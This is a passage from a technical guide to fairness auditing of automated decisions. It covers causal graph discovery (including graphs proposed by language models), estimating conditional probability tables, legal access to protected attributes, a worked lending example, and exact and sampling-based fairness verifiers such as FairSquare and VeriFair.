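Cohausz and colleagues build this kind of knowledge into the search by sorting variables into three tiers. Protected attributes come first, and no variable from a later tier can affect them. The outcome comes last and can't affect anything. Everything else goes in between. They tried the constraint with three algorithms:

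- PC-Stable starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links between variables that are independent once others are held fixed, and then works out as many directions as it can.
- Hill-climbing adds and deletes arrows one at a time for as long as the fit improves.
- LiNGAM treats each variable as a function of its causes plus independent noise, and looks for the direction in which this works.

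They generated data from eight known graphs, with samples of 500 to 10,000, and counted correct and wrong arrows as a percentage of the number in the true graph:

| Algorithm | Correct, without tiers | Correct, with tiers | Wrong, without tiers | Wrong, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Stable | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill-climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

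The tiers helped, but even the best combination missed about a quarter of the arrows. The test also favoured the tiers, because Cohausz and colleagues chose the protected attributes from variables with no causes in the true graph. In a real audit, another variable, such as occupation, can cause a protected attribute such as disability, and the tiers would then rule out a true arrow.

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, examined how the choice of graph changes a fairness result. They used records of 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. A medical expert helped them draw a reference graph, which linked 27 of the 78 pairs of variables. ICA-LiNGAM, the most successful of the four algorithms they ran, found ten of these links and added three others. FCI, which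 is designed to allow for hidden common causes, found seven and added four.

They then estimated the effects of gender under the expert's graph and under FCI's:

| | Expert's graph | FCI's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Indirect effect | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points and the estimates could easily have fallen on either side of zero. The change in the variables' roles is more informative. FCI's graph kept only one mediator, ejection fraction, which is the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat. Every other mediator became a confounder, so anything it contributed to the gap counted as spurious instead of indirect. The expert's graph is also an imperfect standard, since Nagesh and colleagues relied on a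 single expert and the graph contains cycles.

### Graphs proposed by language models

Language models can use the meaning of variable names, which statistical algorithms ignore. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) combines a language model with statistics. Its program scores each pair of variables by how strongly they are associated, how confident the model's earlier answers about them were, and how rarely the program has already queried the model about them. It then queries the model on whether one variable in the highest-scoring pair causes the other, and adds an arrow if the answer is yes and the arrow would not create a cycle.

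Zanna and Sano tested this on artificial data based on the census variables, so that they knew the true graph. They added random errors and a hidden common cause of education, capital gains and working hours. Methods that used a language model recovered paths such as sex → education → income as well as purely statistical methods, or better. However, fairness researchers often use the census data, so a language model's training data may include many published graphs of them.

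As one step in a method for removing chosen disparities from generated text, Okanović and colleagues gave each model only the names of a protected attribute and an unordered list of other variables. The model had to identify the confounders and put the remaining variables in causal order. A template then added every arrow that the order allowed. There were twelve reference graphs, ten of them hand-made for cases such as hiring, lending and renting, and each model saw every list in five different orders.

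On the ten hand-made cases, OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra exactly matched the reference graph 92 per cent of the time. Gemma 4-31B, the strongest of the four models with downloadable weights, did so 62 per cent of the time. Over all twelve graphs, Astra scored 85 per cent, Gemma 60 per cent, and Llama 3-8B, the weakest model, 12 per cent.

All nine of Astra's mismatches came from two graphs. Five times it placed type of employer before weekly working hours, where the reference has the opposite order. Either order could be right, depending on whether people choose an employer to suit their hours or work the hours their employer requires. Both variables are mediators between sex and salary, so by Plečko and Bareinboim's result the disagreement would not change the direct, indirect or spurious effect on salary.

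The other four came from a case about content moderation, with the author's language as the protected attribute. In three of them, Astra made the content of the message a confounder instead of a mediator, which could change the verdict. The name "message content" is ambiguous because it could refer to the intended meaning, which may exist before the author puts it into any language, or to the content of the finished text, which may depend on the language. An auditor who knows what the data contain could quickly determine which one applies.

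The results suggest that a strong model can provide a good first draft of the roles, but they do not show that it can replace the auditor's reasons. Okanović and colleagues used a language model to help draft the hand-made references, so some of the agreement may reflect what such models tend to produce. The template filled in the arrows automatically, so the test did not cover whether a model can justify a missing arrow or flag a possible hidden cause of both a mediator and the decision.

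### Common errors

Holding a variable constant can create a new association. Cohausz and colleagues give an example with two university courses. Motivation affects whether students pass either course. The professor of the first course discriminates by gender, while the second course is fair.

With invented numbers, half the men and half the women are motivated. In the fair course, 90 per cent of motivated students and 30 per cent of the others pass, so men and women both pass at a rate of 60 per cent. The unfair professor passes 80 per cent of motivated men and 40 per cent of other men, but only 60 and 20 per cent of the corresponding women. An auditor who has no data on motivation might compare men and women with the same result in the unfair course:

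| Result in the unfair course | Men who pass the fair course | Women who pass the fair course |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70% | 75% |
| Failed | 45% | 50% |

The fair course now seems to favour women by five points. This happens because the result in the unfair course is a common effect of gender and motivation. Women needed more motivation to pass the unfair course, so among the students who passed it, the women were more motivated on average than the men. The same was true among those who failed. An algorithm without data on motivation would probably draw an arrow from gender to the result in the fair course.

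Selection into the data can produce the same distortion before the auditor makes any comparison. A lender has repayment records only for people who received loans. If its staff used to demand more of women and relied partly on unrecorded impressions, the women in the records will tend to be safer borrowers than men with similar files. The auditor can represent this by adding a variable for whether someone is in the data, with arrows to it from everything that affects it. Every calculation from the records holds that variable constant.

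A direct effect is one that does not pass through any other variable in the graph, so leaving out a mediator makes an indirect effect look direct. At the firm whose hiring program penalised both names and neighbourhoods, an auditor who left out neighbourhood would report the full 20-point gap as a direct effect of race, when 15 points of it ran through where people lived. In the COMPAS data, the direct arrow from race to recorded reoffending includes the effect of neighbourhood policing because the graph has no variable for it.

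Reversing an arrow distorts an audit most when the arrow runs between the protected attribute and a mediator. The reversal can turn the mediator into a confounder, and the auditor then counts the mediator's contribution to the gap as spurious, as happened with "relationship" in the census data. An auditor with little time should first check which variables the protected attribute can affect.

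## Filling the conditional probability tables

Every variable upstream of the decision needs a conditional probability table. Each table has a row for every combination of values that the variable's direct causes can take, so a graph that looks simple can require hundreds of probabilities.

### Sources for the numbers

Census and survey microdata are anonymised records of individual people. They usually give each person's race, gender, age, education and income, so an auditor can estimate how these variables are related. But they cover residents, who may be quite different from the people who apply for loans or jobs. Estimates from one place or year may also be wrong for another. *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses income data for 49 states and five years from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. It reports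 that the conditional distributions differ strongly between states and years, so a table of income by education that fits California may be wrong for Massachusetts.

Survey estimates also have margins of error. The Census Bureau supplies replicate weights, alternative sets of weights that let users see how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) points out that Folktables, a software package that prepares these data for machine learning research, leaves them out. Auditors who use the package have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

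The operator's own records describe actual applicants, but there are often fewer of them and they may lack the attribute the audit is about. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, give these details for some widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Records after cleaning | Protected attributes | Place and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 45,222 | Sex, race, age | US, 1994 |
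| German credit | 1,000 | Sex, age | Germany, 1973–75 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | Sex, marriage, education | Taiwan, 2005 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race, sex | US, 2013–14 |

Neither credit dataset lists race as a protected attribute, so a lending auditor would have to get the relation between race and income from another source.

If no single source has every variable, the auditor can combine published statistics, such as age by ethnic group from a census and income by age from a tax authority. The usual method, iterative proportional fitting, starts with a rough joint table and rescales it to match each published total in turn, repeating until all the totals fit. The totals rarely determine the whole table, and any relations they don't determine carry over from the rough table. For example, an auditor who starts with equal numbers in every cell assumes that age and income have the same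 relation in every ethnic group.

Expert judgement can fill rows for which nobody has data. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, recommend that experts construct the whole population for a real audit. They warn against fitting it to the data used to train the system, probably because both would share the same defects. If the training data contain few poor women, the modelled population will too, and the audit will reveal little about how the system treats them. An expert's estimate has no sample size, so it helps to record a plausible range with it.

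Auditors can also choose values to stress-test the system. Boetius and his co-authors suggest that an auditing body could try to design a population in which the system fails. Such a failure proves that the system can produce a gap, but the auditor still has to argue that real applicants could resemble that population. Chosen values can also test the audit method itself. Zanna and Sano added direct effects of race and sex on income to their artificial census data, and replaced 5 per cent of the category labels at random to imitate recording errors.

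### Counting and smoothing

The simplest way to fill a row from individual records is to count. If 300 of the 500 older women in a survey have high incomes, the probability of a high income in that row is 0.6. Counting works badly when a row has few people. If a survey contains three people with some combination of characteristics and none has a high income, the estimate is zero, and the population model will never generate a high-income applicant with that combination.

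Smoothing avoids this by adding a few imaginary people to every count:

P(x | c) = (n_xc + α) / (n_c + αK)

Here n_c is the number of people with the combination of causes c, n_xc is the number of those who have the value x, K is the number of possible values, and α is the number of imaginary people added for each value. With α = 1 and two income levels, the estimate for the group of three becomes 1/5, or 20 per cent.

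The same calculation can give the uncertainty of each row. *A Bayesian network model for predicting cardiovascular risk* (2021) uses this kind of smoothing and keeps the full range of plausible values for each probability. In its data on workers, about 3 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 and 18 per cent of those aged 64 to 74 slept too little. The probability that the older group's true share was higher was almost 100 per cent. When the oldest group was compared with people aged 54 to 64, that probability was only 75.7 per cent, which is weak evidence that the two rows differ.

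Smoothing affects small groups more than large ones, which can distort a fairness audit. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people in one group have high incomes, and two of ten in another. Both rates are 20 per cent, but smoothing with α = 1 leaves the first at 20 and raises the second to 25. The auditor could instead add imaginary people in the same proportions as the whole population, which would leave both rates at 20 per cent. But this hides real differences. If four of the ten had high incomes, adding ten imaginary people at the general rate of 20 per cent would lower the small group's estimate from 40 to 30 per cent.

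### How tables grow

Suppose income depends on race with four categories, gender with two, age with five and socioeconomic background with four. The income table then has 4 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 160 rows. Adding another cause with three categories would increase this to 480 rows.

A sample of 10,000 people has an average of about 62 for each of the 160 rows, but real groups vary widely in size. A combination that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population gets about 20 people. If ten of them have high incomes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the high-income share runs from roughly 28 to 72 per cent. To narrow it to five points either side, the auditor would need about 385 people in that row, which requires a sample of more than 190,000. In the datasets above, a group with the same 0.2 per cent share would have about 90 people in Adult, 12 in COMPAS and two in German credit.

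If the 10,000 applicants are draws from the population model rather than real people, an auditor can draw more, but that doesn't make a row more accurate if its probability came from 20 survey respondents. A million draws would make the result very precise, but that probability might still be off by 20 percentage points.

### Merging categories

Auditors can shrink a table by merging the categories of a cause. Boetius and his co-authors did this for MiniACSIncome, a model of the US population that they built to test software for proving whether neural networks are fair. They used 102,621 census survey records from 2018, covering people over 16 with some work and income, and eight variables: sex, type of employer, education, weekly hours, marital status, race, household relationship and age. These variables have 2.4 billion possible combinations, about 23,000 per record, which is too many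 to estimate the joint distribution by counting each combination.

With a Bayesian network, they could fit one small table at a time, starting with the variables that have no causes and working down the graph. To find the distribution of education among white men, for example, they used the frequencies among the white men in the data. Age, a cause of marital status, had 78 values, which was too many for the table, so they merged them into three bands, 17–34, 35–59 and 60–95.

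The modelled people still have exact ages, but a 17-year-old is as likely to be married as a 34-year-old with the same values for any other causes of marital status. This probably does little harm in an audit for sex, which is what MiniACSIncome is for, but an auditor studying age would need narrower age bands.

Other researchers have grouped ages differently. *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (2017) uses ten-year bins only while the program learns which variables are related, and the finished data have exact ages. *The FEDHC Bayesian network learning algorithm* (2020) splits age at the median, into 14–34 and 35 or over. An auditor can't detect anything specific to people over 60 in a population with only those two bands. Researchers use such coarse categories partly because, as Le Quy and colleagues explain, many programs that learn Bayesian networks cannot handle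 continuous variables efficiently.

Another option is to leave small groups out. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) forms groups from census categories such as race, age and occupation, and keeps a category only if it holds more than 1 per cent of the data. A similar cut-off for combinations of categories would exclude the 0.2 per cent group, even though the auditor may be most worried about a group that small.

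### Building a table from weights on the arrows

An auditor can also give each arrow a weight and calculate the whole table from the weights. *A Causal Linear Model to Quantify Edge Flow and Edge Unfairness* (Ravishankar, Malviya and Ravindran, 2020) does this for an invented population of bail applicants. The graph includes race (African American, Hispanic or white), gender (male, female or other), age (over 35 or not), and literacy, employment and criminal history (two values each). The bail decision depends directly on all of these except age, so its table has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 rows.

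For a variable V with causes A, each probability is a weighted sum:

P(v | causes) = Σ_A θ(A→V) × λ(A=a→V=v)

The weight θ is the strength of an arrow, and the weights on all the arrows into V add up to one. The score λ is the probability that V would have the value v when A has the value a, if A were the only cause. Suppose employment depends on race, age and gender with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a person's scores for being employed are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their probability of being employed is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.52. For the bail decision, four free weights and 12 scores are enough to produce all 72 rows.

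Ravishankar and his co-authors generated tables for 625 combinations of weights and mostly succeeded in recovering the weights from the tables. When the true weight on the arrow from race to bail was 0.33, for example, their estimates were between 0.33 and 0.40. They also estimated the tables from random samples. With more than 1,000 cases, the recovered weights were always close to those from the true tables.

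These results show that the method works when the tables are weighted sums, as they were here because the researchers built them that way. The experiment used no bail records, so it provides no evidence that judges weigh race and criminal history this way. The researchers note that tables with a non-linear form would need a non-linear model.

### Consequences for intersectional findings

An intersectional finding concerns a combination of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman. Weighted sums cannot represent a disadvantage that exists only for the combination. Suppose 60 per cent of white men, white women and Black men are employed, but only 30 per cent of Black women. With groups of equal size, the closest weighted sum is:

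| | True rate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 67.5% |
| White women | 60% | 52.5% |
| Black men | 60% | 52.5% |
| Black women | 30% | 37.5% |

The model understates the disadvantage of Black women and shows a false one for white women and Black men. Merging categories can cause similar errors if it combines the affected group with a larger one.

Full tables avoid this problem, but an auditor who searches 160 combinations will find some differences by chance. If each test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, about eight combinations will seem unusual even when none is. It's safer to choose the combinations before looking at the results, and to report how many real people each one includes. A wide interval that includes zero means the data are insufficient, and the auditor should not present it as evidence of equal treatment.

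An auditor can submit as many applications from older Black women as they like and learn exactly how the system responds to each. But if the table is sparse, the auditor remains uncertain about how common each kind of application is within this group, and therefore about the group's average result.

### Access to protected attributes

Many operators don't know their applicants' race, and the law may restrict collecting it. Article 4a of the EU AI Act now sets the conditions for using special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They don't include gender or age, although ordinary data protection law still covers both.

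The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the article in July 2026. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems had this permission. It now extends to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if bias could cause serious harm such as unlawful discrimination. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives recruitment and credit scoring as likely uses.

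The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. A population model produces synthetic data, so an operator would have to explain why testing on that data is not enough. A good reason might be that nobody knows whether the modelled applicants resemble the real ones. The operator must also secure the data, control and document access to it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. Other parties must not have access, so an outside auditor may need to ask the operator to run the tests.

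In the United States, the rules vary by sector. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long prohibited lenders from asking about race or sex in most cases. It makes exceptions for mortgages, where lenders must collect this information, and for certain self-tests. Auditors of other loans often infer race from surnames and addresses.

Inference introduces errors. Let q₁ be the share of people labelled as group 1 who really belong to it, and q₀ the same for group 0. If the errors are unrelated to the decision within each true group, then

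measured gap = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true gap

If labels are 80 per cent correct in both groups, a 20-point gap appears as a 12-point gap. Even the 5 per cent error rate in Zanna and Sano's data would shrink a gap between two groups of equal size by a tenth.

But the errors are usually related to the decision, because the system may use the same information that the labels are inferred from. Take the hiring program from earlier, which interviewed 54 per cent of white applicants and 34 per cent of Black applicants. Suppose the auditor labels everyone in the wealthy Heights as white and everyone in the Flats as Black. These labels are about 75 per cent correct, so the formula predicts a measured gap of about ten points. The auditor would actually find a gap of 32.5 points, because the program favours people from the Heights and the labels put all of them in the white group.

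### The lending example

The rest of the audit uses one small example, in which a lender decides on applications from two equally large ethnic groups. All its numbers are invented. It has four variables:

- A, the protected attribute, is 0 or 1 for the two groups.
- Z, a confounder, is 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones.
- W, a mediator, is 1 for high income and 0 for low income.
- Ŷ, the decision, is 1 for approval.

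Arrows run from A and Z to W, and from W and Z to the decision. A dashed arrow joins A and Z, because one group is younger on average. Older people make up 60 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1. The probability of a high income is 0.6 + 0.2Z − 0.2A:

| Group (A) | Age (Z) | Share of the group | Probability of high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Younger (0) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | Older (1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
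| 1 | Younger (0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Older (1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The lender is considering two rules. Rule 1 approves an application with probability 0.3 + 0.4W + 0.1Z − 0.1A, so it has an additional arrow from A to the decision. Rule 2 drops the last term and never sees the applicant's group:

| Group | Age | Rule 1, low income | Rule 1, high income | Rule 2, low income | Rule 2, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
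| 0 | Younger | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | Older | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Younger | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Older | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In a real audit, the auditor would get the second table by running the lender's system. Both tables are additive. Rule 1 takes ten points from every member of group 1 regardless of age or income, with no extra penalty for any combination.

### Checks before use

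The probabilities in each row must sum to one across the variable's possible values. This is automatic in the lending example, because the probability of a low income is one minus the probability of a high one, but rounding and typing errors are easy to make in longer tables.

Next, the auditor multiplies the tables together and compares the totals with known figures. In the lending example, the tables imply that 72 per cent of group 0, 48 per cent of group 1 and 60 per cent of all applicants have high incomes. If the lender's records showed 50 per cent overall, at least one table would have to change.

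The auditor should then check that the implied correlations are plausible. In the example, high income has a correlation of −0.24 with membership of group 1 and +0.24 with being older. Boetius and colleagues drew 10,000 people from their census network and found that the distribution of each variable and the correlations matched the original records reasonably well. They had fitted the network to those same records, so agreement with an independent source would be stronger evidence.

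Auditors can also check whether the modelled population includes people with impossible attributes. Boetius and his co-authors reused an older set of fairness tests in which some of the modelled people had negative ages. One of the three neural networks passed the demographic parity test on two such populations, but failed on both when the researchers restricted the variables to realistic ranges.

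A population can pass all these checks and still be wrong about combinations. Here is the lending example next to an alternative:

| Applicants | High income, lending example | High income, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, younger | 60% | 40% |
| Group 0, older | 80% | 93% |
| Group 1, younger | 40% | 53% |
| Group 1, older | 60% | 40% |

Both populations have the same share of high incomes in each ethnic group and in each age group, and the same correlation between every pair of variables. But in the alternative population, older people in group 1 are much poorer, and younger people in group 1 are better off than younger people in group 0. To choose between the two populations, the auditor needs a source that records group, age and income for the same people.

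## Running the system on the modelled population

Once the tables are filled in, the auditor can estimate each group's approval rate by drawing applicants from the population model, submitting them to the decision system and counting the approvals. The auditor can instead calculate the rates exactly if there are few enough kinds of applicant to try them all, or if the auditor can read the system's code.

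### Group rates in the lending example

Sampling follows the causal order, so that every variable's direct causes already have values when the auditor draws the variable itself. To create a member of group 1 in the lending example, the auditor:

1. draws an age, which is older 40 per cent of the time;
2. draws an income from the row for that group and age, so that a younger applicant has a high income 40 per cent of the time;
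3. submits the application and records the decision.

The ages must come from group 1's own age distribution. If the auditor drew both groups' ages from the whole population, the age difference between the groups would disappear, and the result would no longer measure the gap.

The exact calculation multiplies the same tables together and adds up the results:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ_z Σ_w P(z | a) × P(w | a, z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | a, z, w)

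For group 1 under Rule 1, which takes ten points from every member of that group, the sum has four terms:

| Applicant | Share of group 1 | Approval probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, low income | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| Younger, high income | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Older, low income | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| Older, high income | 0.24 | 0.7 | 0.168 |

The products add up to 0.432. Doing the same for the other group and the other rule gives:

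| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 64.8% | 43.2% | −21.6 points | 0.67 |
| Rule 2 | 64.8% | 53.2% | −11.6 points | 0.82 |

Rule 1 fails the four-fifths test and Rule 2 narrowly passes it. Neither satisfies demographic parity. Rule 2 ignores the applicant's group, but more than half of the gap remains because members of group 1 are younger and have lower incomes.

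### Sampling error

A sampled gap has a 95 per cent margin of about

1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

where p₀ and p₁ are the two approval rates and n is the number of applicants drawn from each group. With 1,000 per group, the margin for Rule 1 is 4.3 points. That is enough to show that the gap is large, but not to measure it precisely. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so reducing it to one point takes about 18,200 applicants per group.

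It can be harder to tell whether a rule passes a threshold than whether a gap exists. Rule 2's true ratio is 0.82, but with 1,000 applicants per group the 95 per cent interval would typically run from 0.76 to 0.88, which includes the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Even with 8,200 applicants per group, the interval would exclude 0.8 only about half the time. Ratios are even harder to estimate when approval rates are low. If a lender approved 2 per cent of one group and 1.6 per cent of the other, a typical interval from 1,000 applicants per group would run from 0.42 to 1.5.

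The auditor can get a much more precise estimate if the system returns its approval probability as well as a yes or no. Averaging the probabilities removes the randomness of the individual decisions, which reduces the margin of error for Rule 1 from 4.3 points to 1.8 with 1,000 applicants per group.

### Exact verification with FairSquare

Researchers in programming languages have used proofs to tackle the same problem. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that takes a decision program's code and a population model and proves whether the ratio of the two groups' rates exceeds a threshold.

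The main example is a small hiring program. In the population model, college rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, with lower numbers for better colleges, and years of experience have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. About 16 per cent of applicants belong to a protected group, and their college rank is five places worse. The program never reads group membership. It hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. Under these assumptions, it hires about 18.6 per cent of the majority and 9.0 per cent of the protected group, a ratio of 0.48.

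FairSquare calculates hiring probabilities as weighted volumes instead of sampling applicants. The population model draws three random values for each applicant (group, college rank and experience), so every possible applicant is a point in three-dimensional space. The majority applicants whom the program hires fill a region of that space. The probability of drawing one of them is the region's volume, with each part weighted by how likely such applicants are.

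The region has a slanted side because the program compares experience with college rank, and in general there is no systematic way to calculate the weighted volume of such a region exactly. The weighted volume of a box is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of falling within each pair of sides. One box contains majority applicants with a college rank between 10 and 20 and more than 15 years of experience. The program hires all of them, and the box has a probability of 0.841 × 0.242 × 0.159, or 0.032. So at least 3.2 per cent of all applicants are majority applicants who get hired. The true figure is about 15.6 per cent, and adding more boxes that don't overlap brings the lower bound closer to it.

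FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. It also fills the space outside the region with boxes, which gives an upper bound. Doing this for each probability in the ratio gives bounds on the ratio, and FairSquare stops once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. A naive search could spend too long on tiny boxes or very unlikely applicants, so the tool extends each box as far as it can and searches first where applicants are common. Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that the bounds converge on the exact values.

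With a threshold of 0.9, FairSquare proved the hiring program unfair. The researchers then multiplied experience by five in the comparison with college rank, and FairSquare proved the new version fair. The new version also hires far more people, about 87 per cent of the majority and 82 per cent of the protected group, which makes a ratio of 0.95 much easier to reach.

For a larger test, they trained 11 programs on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries. Two more programs were modified versions intended to help women. They combined the 13 programs with three population models, making 39 problems, and required women's rate of high salaries to be more than 0.85 times men's. FairSquare had 15 minutes for each main stage of a problem:

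| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent variables | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| First Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Second Bayesian network | 5 | 5 | 3 |

FairSquare solved 32 problems, with 21 fair results and 11 unfair ones. It proved 11 programs fair when the variables were independent. It solved the same 11 under the first Bayesian network, where six of them were unfair. The smallest decision tree, DT4, has four conditions and doesn't use the applicant's sex. When the variables were independent, sex was unrelated to the tree's inputs, so FairSquare proved the tree fair, in about two seconds. Under the first Bayesian network, it proved the same tree unfair in about three seconds.

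One modified program was a decision tree given a 15 per cent chance of overturning a low-salary decision. The change turned the tree from unfair to fair under both Bayesian networks and lowered its accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent.

The unsolved problems mostly involved programs that compare weighted sums of several variables. These comparisons create regions with slanted boundaries in many dimensions, which are hard to fill with boxes. The largest neural network in the test had only two hidden units, and FairSquare couldn't solve it under any of the population models.

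An exact proof has the advantage that other people can check it. An earlier paper, *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016), notes that an outsider can confirm that the boxes lie in the right regions and add up their probabilities. It also describes a scenario in which a government agency publishes a population model, perhaps based on census data, and organisations have to test their programs against it. The reversal for DT4 suggests how much would then depend on the agency's model.

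### Sampling with a guarantee

In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) returned to sampling but limited the chance of a wrong verdict. Their tool, VeriFair, keeps drawing applicants until that chance is no higher than a chosen level. It only needs to submit applicants and receive decisions, so it works on a system whose code is secret.

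An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the result after every applicant, and stops as soon as it looks clear, has many opportunities to be misled. With a 5 per cent chance of error at each of two checks, the overall chance can be as high as 10 per cent. VeriFair uses a wider margin that stays valid whenever it stops. After n applicants from a group, the margin for that group's approval rate is

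ε = √{[0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] / n}

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that rate. VeriFair combines the margins for the two groups into a margin for the ratio, and stops when the whole range is above or below the threshold.

Suppose the auditor in the lending example accepts a one in ten billion chance of a wrong verdict on the four-fifths ratio. VeriFair would need about 7,700 applicants per group to fail Rule 1 and about 330,000 to pass Rule 2. Rule 2 needs more because its ratio is so close to the threshold. If the ratio were exactly 0.8, VeriFair's sampling and FairSquare's search for boxes might never end.

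Bastani and colleagues tested VeriFair on FairSquare's 39 problems, again with a one in ten billion chance of error. VeriFair solved each problem in under 200 seconds and was faster than FairSquare on 30. FairSquare did better in this rerun than in the original experiment, but still ran out of time on four. VeriFair classified the same seven of the 13 programs as unfair under both Bayesian networks, and all 13 as fair under independent variables. For DT4, it used about 92,000 applicants to establish fairness under independent variables and 6,200 to establish unfairness under the first Bayesian network.

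They also tried a much larger system, a neural network that classifies sketches as dogs or not dogs. A second network served as the population model by generating sketches in the style of people from the United States or from elsewhere. Together the two networks had about 16 million parameters. To count as fair, the classifier had to recognise dogs in the non-US sketches at least 0.85 times as often as in the US ones. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to determine that the classifier was unfair. The true ratio was about 0.59. When the researchers moved the threshold to 0.60, with a looser error limit of one in 100,000, VeriFair took 84 hours to reach a result. At 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours.

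FairSquare produces a proof, whereas VeriFair produces an answer with a small probability of error. In practice, an error probability of one in ten billion hardly matters when the probabilities in the population model may be wrong by several percentage points.

### Graphical models

Other verifiers use the structure of the population model to calculate rates efficiently. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) expresses the calculation as a stochastic satisfiability problem, which involves finding the probability that a logical formula is true when some of its variables are random. As with FairSquare, the result applies to a distribution of applicants rather than a particular test sample.

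Ghosh, Basu and Meel's later method, in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (2022), is for linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. The approval rate is then the probability that the weights of a randomly chosen person's features add up to at least the threshold. They call computing this probability a stochastic subset-sum problem, and use a graphical model, such as a Bayesian network, to represent how the features are related. They report that earlier verifiers modelled correlations between features imprecisely, which made them less accurate.

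The lending example shows why correlations matter. Suppose the lender replaced either rule with a points system that gave two points for a high income and one for being older, and approved anyone with three points. Only older people with high incomes would qualify, and they make up 48 per cent of group 0 and 24 per cent of group 1. A verifier that treated age and income as independent within each group would multiply 0.72 by 0.6 and 0.48 by 0.4, and calculate approval rates of 43.2 and 19.2 per cent. The ratio of group 1's approval rate to group 0's would then be 0.44 instead of 0.50.

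Some systems decide with incomplete information, and a comparison of overall rates may miss how they treat particular disclosures. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, look for discrimination patterns, in which revealing a protected attribute changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a chosen amount δ:

|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ

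Here d is the favourable decision, x is the protected information, and y is any other information the system has, possibly none. Under Rule 1, for example, a random applicant has a 54 per cent chance of approval. Given only that the applicant belongs to group 1, the chance falls to 43.2 per cent. This drop of 10.8 points is a pattern for any smaller δ.

Selvam and his co-authors work with probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that allow fast calculation of conditional probabilities. Some Bayesian networks can be converted into this form. One circuit, learned from COMPAS data that the researchers had adjusted to make it fairer, had a demographic parity gap of only 1.9 points. It still contained 659 discrimination patterns of more than five points, and the largest was 22.5 points. Their search algorithm can certify that a circuit has no patterns. Their sampling algorithm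 finds patterns much faster but can't prove that none exist.

### Neural networks

FairSquare's calls to an SMT solver are slow, and Boetius and colleagues replaced them with a method called branch and bound. It starts with a box containing every possible applicant and calculates bounds on the neural network's score for anyone in the box. If the lower bound is high enough for approval, the whole box counts towards the approval rate. If the upper bound is too low, the whole box counts as rejections. Otherwise the algorithm splits the box, for example into applicants under and over 40, and repeats the calculation for each part. It works on the boxes with the highest probability first, so the bounds on the approval rate narrow quickly.

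Within 15 minutes, branch and bound solved four more of FairSquare's neural network problems than FairSquare did. On the problems both solved, branch and bound took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657.

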